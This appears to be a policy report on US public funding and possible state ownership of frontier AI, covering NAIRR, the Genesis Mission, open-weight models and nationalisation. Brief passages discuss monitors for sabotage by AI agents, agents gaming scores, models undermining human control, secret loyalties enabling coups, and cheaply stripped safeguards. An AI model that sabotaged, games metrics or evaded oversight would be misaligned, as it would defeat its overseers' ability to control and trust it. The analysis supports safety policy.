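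Researchers wanted far more computing time than the NAIRR Pilot could provide. *One Year In*, a blog post by OpenMined, a non-profit that took part, cites a figure of nearly 100 million hours of chip time requested in the first year. CSET counted about 3.3 million hours available to AI projects. The two figures use different units and dates, so their ratio only roughly indicates the size of the shortage. The pilot's slides from spring 2025 list 350 approved projects out of more than 600 requests. Many smaller projects probably got what they needed, while the most ambitious did not.

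The same slides show that 80% of partners' contributions were in use. A fifth went unused during a shortage, which suggests that some partners gave what they could spare, and that this was not always what researchers needed. With cash, the programme could buy the equipment that researchers do need.

About 900 research teams and educators had used the NAIRR pilot by the time NSF made it permanent, according to *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a blog post by Granted AI, which sells grant-writing tools. One team studied whether AI models could untie knots in images of rope. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that the models did well on simple knots and worse on more complex ones. Robotics researchers can use this result, which a company might never have published.

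A few good projects do not show that the whole programme was worth its cost. NSF planned a narrow evaluation for fiscal 2026. The evaluators would choose one topic area and examine either its lessons for a larger programme or the early breakthroughs it had produced, relying partly on interviews and documents. No results appear to be public. A stronger study would compare the approved teams with similar teams that just missed approval, drawn from the 250 or so unsuccessful requests.

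In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a permanent operations centre. The centre will build a single website for applicants, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply computers (UC San Diego Today, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The award averages $7 million a year and pays for administration and support, not a large new stock of chips. NSF also gave the university $24.5 million for a platform that helps researchers find and share data. Hoke (2026), in *Building the Future of AI Accessibility*, gives the resource's new official name as the National Architecture for Innovation, Research, and Resource-sharing, which keeps the acronym NAIRR but drops the words "artificial intelligence".

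Some new capacity may come from a separate $100 million programme of state and regional hubs. Bennet (2026), in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*, reports that NSF will start with ten. If they shared the money equally, each would get $10 million, enough to run about 380 advanced chips for a year at an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour. Spreading the money widely helps colleges that have no AI computing, but a safety team that needs 2,000 chips for a month would have to use several hubs at once.

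### National laboratories and the Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's national laboratories have supercomputers, permanent scientific staff and people cleared to work with weapons secrets. They suit work that is too large, too long or too sensitive for a university. In November 2025, President Trump put them at the centre of the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

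About 15 agencies have pledged more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). These sums may overstate the new support, because companies can value their gifts at list price, which may be well above what the computing costs them, and agencies can pledge money they would have spent on research anyway. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting funds from other research (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

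The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed capping funding for Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission is "limited by funding".

The department had chosen 297 projects by the end of the first year. In its October round, it gave $159 million to 12 of the more advanced ones, an average of about $13 million each. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), one team will build a computer simulation of an experimental fusion machine, another will design chips that survive in space, and a third will map underground heat for geothermal power. All three teams use AI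 as a tool for other research rather than studying how AI systems fail.

It is too early to judge whether the mission works. Productivity in science is hard to measure, and the number of projects measures only how much the department has started. Membership is no better a guide, since Burt counted more than 340 members in the mission's consortium in July, while Gil told Wilkinson in November that there were about 70. The department could instead pick a few tasks, such as designing a new enzyme, and each year record how long they take and what they cost, with and without AI.

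The laboratories would also be a good place for some safety research, such as testing whether models help with nuclear or biological weapons and running experiments on agents on isolated networks. One per cent of the pledged $5 billion would be $50 million, almost twice what the administration has requested for CAISI.

### Prizes and promises to buy

An agency offering a prize describes a result and pays whoever achieves it first or best. This works when success is easy to judge and nobody knows who is most likely to find the answer. From 2023 to 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. It paid out $29.5 million, including $4 million to the winners. In the final round the systems found 54 flaws the organisers had planted and 18 real ones. DARPA also had the finalists publish their systems, so the public got seven working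 tools for about $4.2 million each in prize money. The average award in the Genesis Mission's October round was about three times as much.

Prize contestants pay their own costs until they win, which favours teams with savings or rich backers. DARPA reduced this advantage by giving money to small companies at the start and to all seven finalists before the last round. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft includes a section on federal "grand challenges" in AI and a separate prize for forecasting employment.

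A purchase commitment goes further, because a funder promises to buy a product in quantity if somebody makes it. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion towards pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reported that companies had developed three vaccines and that more than 150 million children had received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Nobody can know how many doses the companies would have supplied without the promise.

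The same approach could work for a tool that many agencies need, such as software that monitors AI agents. The government might promise to buy $50 million of any monitor that catches at least 95% of sabotage attempts in a secret test and raises few false alarms. It would pay nothing if no monitor passed. The test would be hard to write, because suppliers will design their monitors to pass it. A monitor could pass and still miss a kind of sabotage that the test's designers had not imagined.

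### What the government can afford beside $740 billion

Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The four plans total up to about $740 billion.

| Public programme | Amount | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
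|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, agencies' pledges | Over $5 billion | 2.5 days |
| Genesis Mission, Senate committee's ceiling for fiscal 2027 | $467.8 million | 5.5 hours |
| Genesis Mission, October awards | $159 million | 1.9 hours |
| NSF's regional hubs | $100 million | 71 minutes |
| NAIRR operations centre, five years | $35 million | 25 minutes |

The table exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the companies' total includes Amazon's warehouses and data centres that serve ordinary customers. But even a tenth of that total would be almost 15 times the Genesis pledges.

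At that ratio, the government cannot build its own frontier developer out of research budgets, or give universities as much compute as the leading companies have. It can still afford work whose cost depends on the size of the problem. Developing a test for sabotage costs about the same whether Amazon spends $20 billion or $220 billion, and so does repairing widely used software, collecting a public data set, or repeating a company's safety experiment on a small model. At $3 an hour, even the 100 million hours of chip time that researchers requested in the NAIRR pilot's first year would cost $300 million, less than the companies spend in four hours.

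Private spending makes public research more expensive because AI companies compete with public researchers for the same chips and people. If the price of chip time doubled, a fixed grant would buy half as many experiments. Agencies could protect researchers from price increases by reserving computing capacity years ahead and awarding hours of chip time instead of dollars.

Some experiments need access that no affordable amount of compute will provide. To find out how a company's unreleased model behaves, for example, outsiders need the company's permission or a law that makes it cooperate.

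### Paying for compute and checking

Two results from 2026 suggest that research money now buys different things. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes work at Anthropic in which AI agents acted as researchers on ten measurable failures of small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

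In October Anthropic published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Working with Theorem, the company had its model Claude write proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A computer can check such a proof line by line, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false.

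This kind of work used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of a secure operating system, took 20 person-years. The Institute for Progress estimates that a federal specialist costs $350,000 a year, so at that rate the work would cost $7 million. Most software libraries would need far less work than an operating system, but few of their maintainers could have paid even $700,000.

Both results suggest spending less of a grant on salaries and more on compute and checking. A $10 million grant would pay for about 28 specialists for a year and leave almost nothing for chips. Hiring 12 specialists instead would leave $5.8 million, enough to run about 220 chips all year at $3 an hour each. The specialists would spend more of their time choosing problems and checking results, while agents ran most of the experiments.

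There are good reasons not to move all the money. Chen and colleagues gave the agents failures that people had already defined and could measure. The most serious risk is that a model might try to undermine human control, and Cotra has pointed out that no settled measure of it exists. Deciding what to measure still takes experienced people, and public funders should pay for more of them. The models in the study were small, and a method that works on them may fail on a frontier model. An agent working towards a score may also find a way to raise it without removing the problem.

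A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. For one library used with RISC-V processors, Anthropic's proofs show that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They do not cover larger inputs or programs that run several tasks at once. A memory-safe library can also still leak a password through a design mistake. When maintainers change the code, somebody has to update the proof.

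Proofs make purchase commitments much easier to write, since a computer can check whether the supplier has delivered. The government could offer $200,000 for a proof of memory safety in each of 500 widely used libraries, paying only for proofs that passed and spending at most $100 million. Independent experts would have to specify in advance exactly what each proof must show, or suppliers would choose properties that are easy to prove. For alignment research, where no proof is available, a funder could set aside part of every programme's budget for other teams to repeat the most important experiments on different models.

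If the best research agents run on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the shift will send more public funding for safety research to the companies whose models that research is meant to check. A company could also withdraw its model halfway through a project. Open-weight models would reduce dependence on these companies, even if they were less capable. Researchers also need open weights for their experiments, as Chen and colleagues did, because they cannot retrain a model that stays on a company's servers.

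### American open-weight models

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In October 2026, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, all came from China, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The US government has not settled on a response. In July, officials and members of Congress were considering bans or tight limits on open-weight models, despite opposition from much of the technology industry (Washington Examiner, *China blows past America on AI*, 2026). By September, a congressional panel had instead advanced a bill to promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

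On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), one of their main questions was whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The chairmen concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on both price and performance.

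*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the chairmen's 12 recommendations, which include an American open-weight initiative, a list of the AI components inside each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairmen also asked President Trump to give American developers of open models access to federal computers and to have agencies use those developers' products.

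#### The comparison with Huawei

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models to telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress was warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it.

The comparison is fair about cheap products spreading before anyone examines them, but weaker on how hard the products are to remove. Replacing a model requires no work on towers, and the committee itself wrote that it "can take months of work", not years. Finding the models is harder, since a company can modify one, rename it and build it into another product. An agency cannot remove a model it does not know it has, so the proposed list of components is more urgent than a ban.

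The committee also argued that Chinese models may no longer be six months behind in hacking, but its main example shows a gap of five months, in line with UK AISI's estimates. An American developer reported that the newest model from Zhipu, also called Z.ai, could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is still a short time to prepare for a model that anyone can download.

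#### The misuse objection and its reply

The committee's evidence about danger also applies to American open models. The committee found that users can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. It also cited a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Criminals could misuse an open model that American taxpayers had helped to fund in the same ways, and nobody could recall it once it was released.

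Supporters can reply that a release should be judged by how much danger it adds, since the Chinese models remain available whether or not an American one is published. If anyone can already download a model that writes working attacks, an American model of similar ability gives criminals little they don't already have, while defenders get a model they can inspect and run on their own machines.

This reply is convincing only for models no more dangerous than those already public, and somebody has to check that separately for each danger. A model that is average at hacking could be unusually good at designing pathogens. The argument could also justify steady escalation if each country's developers pointed to the other's latest release. And Chinese developers could build on an American model as easily as anyone else.

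The government could use public funding to manage the risk. Its review framework reportedly exempts open models, so officials now have little say over when a developer publishes one. In exchange for federal compute, a developer could agree by contract to let CAISI test its model before release and compare it with the strongest model anyone can download. If the new model were clearly more dangerous, the developer could sell access to it but not publish the weights until downloadable models posed a similar danger.

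#### What to pay for

The United States already has open-weight models, including Muse Glimmer from Meta, Nemotron from Nvidia and Inkling from the startup Thinking Machines. Meta plans to spend up to $145 billion this year, so it does not need free federal chips. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, so it has a commercial reason to keep releasing them. Free federal compute would make more difference to universities and small companies.

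Competing with China on price would be expensive. The committee found that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing, and an American subsidy might have to last as long as theirs. According to *Two Loops*, published by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, China also gains from using its open models in factories and robots, where they produce data that American developers cannot easily copy. Making American chatbots cheaper would not produce comparable data.

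But Chinese models may become less attractive even if the US government does not subsidise American ones. Some of their new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. Such restrictions would make American customers more willing to pay extra for a domestic alternative.

Public funding should go first to small research models whose developers publish the training data and methods as well as the weights. These models cost little compared with a frontier model, they add little to the risk of misuse, and safety researchers need them. Agencies could also buy services based on American open models for routine work such as summarising documents, which would support the developers with money the agencies would spend anyway. Paying for an open model near the frontier is much harder to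 justify, because it would cost the most, carry the greatest risk, and duplicate work that companies may do without help.

Congress could tell fairly quickly whether such a programme was failing. Signs of failure would include recipients publishing older models while keeping their best ones closed, most of the compute going to companies that could have bought their own, and agencies praising American open models while continuing to buy others.

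## Deciding whether the state should own or run frontier AI

In 2026 several politicians wanted the government to hold shares in frontier developers, whether or not it had funded their research, and others wanted the state to build the most capable models itself. Some executives have also raised the idea. In March Sam Altman said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to destinyland's Slashdot post *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at almost every mental task. Altman added that nationalisation did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", Futurism reported. By June Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, thought supporters of nationalisation had the momentum, according to Fortune (2026).

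The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says "nationalization" can "obscure as much as it clarifies". People use the word both for a small shareholding that gives the state no influence and for a state laboratory that replaces the companies. The options are easier to compare by how much income, information and power to stop something dangerous each would give the state.

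### Six degrees of control

| Option | Income for the state | Information | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority shares | A share of any profits | What other shareholders get, unless officials negotiate more | Almost none |
| Golden share | Little or none | Only what the terms require | A veto over listed decisions |
| Utility-style licence | Fees and ordinary taxes | Inspections and regular reports | Suspension of the licence |
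| Joint public-private project | Whatever the contract sets | Daily contact through shared staff | Shared with the companies |
| Single government project | Sales, less the full cost | Nearly everything inside the project | Complete inside the project |
| Full nationalisation | All profits and all losses | Everything the company knows | Complete, while staff cooperate |

The US government's stake in Intel shows how little influence or information a minority shareholding can give a state. In August 2025 the government put $8.9 billion, already promised to Intel under other programmes, into about 10% of the company. The Treasury may make money from the shares, but the government got no board seat and no right to inside information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

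A golden share lets its holder veto certain decisions, however small the holder's investment. The US government obtained one in US Steel in June 2025, when it allowed the Japanese company Nippon Steel to buy the firm. The president can block plant closures and moves of production abroad, among other things. That September, officials used the threat of a veto to keep an Illinois plant working. Unlike a plant closure, a dangerous training run could begin without anyone outside the developer knowing, so a veto over AI decisions would need a reporting duty.

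Under a utility-style licence, a private company needs continuing permission to operate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for example, keeps inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant and can order a reactor to shut down. But the NRC approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, partly because of high building costs and the Three Mile Island accident. Even a one-year licensing process would seriously burden AI companies that release several models a year. Utility regulators also usually set prices, which makes little sense while AI companies are competing for customers.

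In a joint project, companies and the government would pool researchers and computers under contract. A single government project would put all frontier training under one state-directed organisation, though private companies could still sell products based on its models. Under full nationalisation, the government would become the owner of the existing companies and take on their customers, staff and debts.

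A government can also gain control of a company without owning it. It can add powers one at a time, such as vetting staff, limiting customers or posting officials inside the company, until managers need its agreement for every important decision. Some writers call this soft nationalisation. The government would take over the company only as a last resort, because it could get most of what it wanted more easily. In June 2026, officials held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI without needing shares in either company.

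### What a 10% stake would cost, and the votes it would carry

OpenAI was worth $852 billion after its March 2026 funding round, according to a CNBC report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). At that price, 10% of the existing shares would cost $85.2 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares instead, the government would pay $94.7 billion for a 10% stake, because its money would add to the company's value (94.7 is 10% of 852 + 94.7). The March valuation may be out of date, and such a large purchase could push up the price.

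If the Treasury borrowed $85.2 billion at an assumed rate of 4.5%, it would pay $3.8 billion a year in interest. That is about 45 times the $84 million budget that the Institute for Progress proposes for CAISI.

How many votes a share carries depends on the company's rules. Anthropic's filing to go public, dated 26 October 2026, gives ordinary shareholders almost no control, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026). A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. On almost everything else, one share, held through a company the seven founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote.

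The table shows what stakes would be worth at OpenAI's March valuation and the votes they would carry under a rule like Anthropic's, assuming all other shares have equal votes.

| Share of the company | Price at $852 billion | Votes under a rule like Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $42.6 billion | 2.5% |
| 10% | $85.2 billion | 5.0% |
| 50% | $426 billion | 25.0% |
| Every ordinary share | $852 billion | 49.9% |

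A government that bought every ordinary share would still lose a vote against the founders by 0.2 percentage points. The founders keep their majority until the number of them in the holding company has stayed below three for 90 days.

Officials could bargain for better terms, or Congress could override a company's voting rules, but the power would then come from the bargain or the law, and the government could get it without buying the shares. A golden share would give the state control through a single share with the right terms, as Anthropic's founders have.

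### Shares for the public

On 5 June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Five days later he said he would invite 12 or 15 executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". In early July, news emerged that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake. Altman wanted every leading AI company to give the same share to an American sovereign fund, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

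Trump said the public would "become very rich". A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion. Divided among some 340 million Americans, it would come to a one-time payment of about $125 each.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants the public to own half of the big AI companies. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would put a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call (2026), which considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that everyone should share in the wealth from AI because it is built on "the collective knowledge of humanity".

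Sanders's plan, as first announced, would also give the government equal representation on each company's board and the power to block harmful decisions, according to The Deep Dive's *Sanders Bill Would Force AI Companies to Hand 50% of Their Equity*. Under the text released on 18 June, an independent seven-member commission would manage the fund and hold its voting shares, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026).

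*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, puts the fund's expected size at $7 trillion. For half their stock to be worth that much, the taxed companies would have to be worth $14 trillion together. Half of OpenAI at its March valuation would supply only 6% of the fund, so most of the rest would have to come from much larger companies or from a steep rise in share prices. If the fund reached $7 trillion and paid out 4% a year, each American would get about $820 annually.

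It is unclear where that cash would come from. Fast-growing AI companies rarely pay dividends, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. The fund might have to sell shares to pay the public, and it would lose some of its votes with each sale.

The senator's office also says that companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund and the payments people had come to expect would shrink if share prices fell. The release cites Norway and Alaska as models. Both built their funds from oil income and spread the money across many investments, and Norway's fund may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any listed company. A fund that owned half of a single industry would have far more influence and carry far more risk.

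### Proposals for a national project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission started much of the official debate in November 2024. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

The commission's proposal is milder than its name suggests. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act, so suppliers would have to fill those orders before others. The plan is closest to a joint project with the government as a very large customer, and the commission did not propose that the state own anything.

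Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller case that June in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He presented it mainly as a forecast. He predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because officials would not leave a start-up in charge of something as important as a nuclear arsenal. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to spend trillions on chips and power.

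Aschenbrenner expected the companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily in a joint venture, with a relationship to the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He did not expect the army to employ the researchers. He wanted the Senate to confirm the senior officials, because Congress as a whole had not known about the original Manhattan Project. He expected private companies to develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

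Part of Aschenbrenner's forecast has proved correct so far. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the Super Intelligence Force, and intelligence officials help review new models. But the companies have not merged. They are competing harder than ever, and Anthropic is selling shares to the public, which would complicate a merger. The forecast period runs until the end of 2028.

### Calls for a takeover

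The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors abandoned them. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they complain that both companies first promised to serve humanity and now guard the value of their investors' shares. A company that investors had abandoned would be cheap to buy. A takeover would also keep its model weights out of a bankruptcy sale, where creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder.

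A government that bought a developer would also take on its financial obligations, which for Anthropic include almost $900 billion in spending commitments. A bankruptcy court could cancel many of those contracts, but the developer would be of little use to the government without computers.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the state to act now. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October, he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. His main evidence is a draft bill from Anthropic that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. His broader complaint that a developer is helping to write the rules for its own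 industry is better founded.

Ackerman (2026) argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners of nationalised AI companies should get no compensation, and suggests using the Defense Production Act to take the companies. The piece replied to some readers who had thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout, because France paid shareholders heavily for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s.

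American law is a serious obstacle to a government takeover. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, and the power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act lapsed a year later. jhallard explains in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that presidents have since used the act mostly to steer supplies and pay for factories. A lawful takeover of OpenAI would therefore require an act of Congress and, at the March valuation, cost about as much as the Pentagon spends in a year.

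### Protecting the weights

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone makes a government project necessary, because a private company could not resist Chinese intelligence without the staff vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection that the state can provide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says all American frontier developers are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party already has spies or other access inside them. It also concludes that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

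Governments lose secrets too. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union despite the Army's controls. In 2017 hackers used a stolen National Security Agency tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, finds it unclear whether merging AI projects would improve security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more tempting target, and attackers might start earlier, before the defences were ready. The government could get much of the benefit without a merger by requiring several companies to meet a high security standard and lending them its experts. The security argument therefore supports strict rules and government help more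 strongly than it supports state ownership.

### Racing at home and abroad

Companies that fear losing customers may cut short their safety work. Merging them into a single project would remove most of that pressure inside the United States, though teams within it might still compete. But rivals also look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible. A merger would end these benefits of competition, whereas regulation could reduce the pressure to cut safety work while keeping them.

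The effect on the American lead over China is harder to predict. Pooling all American chips might extend the lead and leave more time for caution in the final stages of development. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, in which case the lead would stay the same or shrink. Forethought adds that it would be politically hard to pause a project created to beat China, however large its lead.

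Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the strongest version of this objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time. They argued that the United States could not hide a crash programme of this size, and that China would see it as a bid for permanent dominance. China could respond with spying, then cyberattacks on the project, and finally strikes on data centres. They expect this threat of sabotage to restrain both sides, much as nuclear deterrence did.

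An American company close to superintelligence might provoke the same response, since Beijing would care more about what the system could do than who owned it. But if the US government declared that it was racing to build superintelligence, that would remove any doubt about American intentions. The commission's wording, "racing to and acquiring", would be an especially bad choice for a government that wanted to reassure a rival.

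### Whether a state owner would be more careful

A state project would not need to please investors, so it could delay a model for three months while researchers checked a worrying result. Aschenbrenner expects such decisions to come up weekly, with ambiguous evidence, and doubts that start-ups would make them well. Private companies have sometimes held back, as when OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, but a competitor can take advantage of the delay.

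The history of nuclear weapons gives less reason for confidence. The government owned the Hanford site in Washington State, where contractors made plutonium under military secrecy and with no outside safety regulator. They left leaking tanks of radioactive waste, and the clean-up will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974, because critics no longer trusted the commission to be strict with an industry it was trying to build.

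A government that ran the only frontier project would have the same conflict of interest. CAISI would be testing the government's own model, and bad results might reach the public only if officials declassified them. Companies today dislike outside evaluators, but METR can still publish criticism of Anthropic. Before training began, a state project would need an independent tester with a legal right to report to Congress.

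### Competence

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes every form of state ownership. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes a form of "soft" nationalisation. He argues that markets reveal which ideas work because many companies try different ones and most fail, whereas officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose which companies and technical approaches deserved support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

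Some American evidence supports his view. The government took control of the telephone network in August 1918, raised rates, and handed it back a year later. More recently, the administration went through two CAISI directors in four months, which is a poor sign for its ability to run something a thousand times larger.

However, a state project does not have to use ordinary civil servants. The University of California ran Los Alamos under contract for more than 60 years, with its own pay scales. The harder problem is that researchers can leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned within days. A government that seized a company against its staff's wishes could keep the existing models but lose the people it needs to build new ones.

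This obstacle will shrink if AI takes over more of the research. Most of a developer's value would then lie in its weights, chips and electricity, which a government can seize. Jhallard already sees frontier developers growing more like heavy industry. Thierer's argument about discovery would also be weaker, since one organisation could have its AI researchers try many approaches at once.

In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) reaches a narrower conclusion than Thierer. Responding to the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, who had compared AI to nuclear weapons, he thinks the comparison has some force for frontier models, but none for chip factories or for start-ups that build products on other companies' models. Even at the frontier, he expects state ownership to make AI slower and less capable, though perhaps safer. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might accept that trade,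 but the commission wants a state programme in order to go faster, and it cannot count on getting both speed and safety.

### Who gets the money

The public can share in AI profits through taxes, without the government choosing any company's directors. A tax also brings in money from developers that were left out of a public fund. Shares have one advantage over taxes, which is that the government still gains if AI companies grow enormously while reporting little taxable profit.

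That gain gives the government a financial interest in the companies' success. If it held the proposed 5% stake in OpenAI and a CAISI report on a dangerous flaw cut the company's value by a tenth, the public fund would lose about $4.3 billion. Officials might publish the report anyway, but they would have a reason to delay. The incentive would be worse if only some companies gave shares, because the government would then profit when OpenAI took customers from Anthropic, a company it has already tried to exclude from government work.

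In June, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) suggested in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that companies might welcome a government stake because they expect to get back more in favourable policy than they give up in stock. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would rather tax the energy that AI uses and build publicly owned AI as an alternative. David Sacks called Bernie Sanders' plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Politicians in both parties mistrust such deals. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Rand Paul, a libertarian Republican, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, have both criticised the administration's interventions in business.

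### Power in fewer hands

Aschenbrenner thinks a private company with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and that a democratic state is the only safe owner. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for more than two centuries, while OpenAI's special governance structure collapsed in its first test.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, give a reason to doubt that those restraints would last. A leader who wants to seize power illegally today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many might refuse. AI systems that could do their work might be loyal to one person. Someone could also give the systems a secret loyalty that testers fail to find, or keep the strongest abilities for a small group. Aschenbrenner relies on officers refusing, but their refusal would no longer matter if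 the state did not need them.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* newsletter lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup. State ownership moves control from the first group to the other two. A single national project puts all three in one chain of command and removes the outside experts who have the skill and motive to expose a plot. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would be impossible if there were only one supplier.

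A well-designed project could have safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models, limiting its legal powers and publishing its risk assessments. Forethought considers these weaker than real competition, because a government can cancel its own policy. The group's tentative judgment is that a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, though it stresses how uncertain this is. (A version shared among allied governments, which Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines, would spread control more widely.)

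This is the most persuasive argument against a single project, because a group that had used a state laboratory to take permanent control could not be voted out, whereas a slow or wasteful laboratory could be reformed or closed. The risk from private developers is also serious, but several companies and the government can currently watch one another, and a merger would end that.

### The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed

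Supporters of a national effort often point to past successes. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, had almost the opposite design to the Manhattan Project. It began in May 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccine that December.

| | Manhattan Project | Operation Warp Speed | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | The Army | The government, with some company money | Investors and customers |
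| Owner of the result | The government | The vaccine companies | The AI companies |
| Goal | A working bomb | A safe, effective vaccine | More capable models, with no end point |
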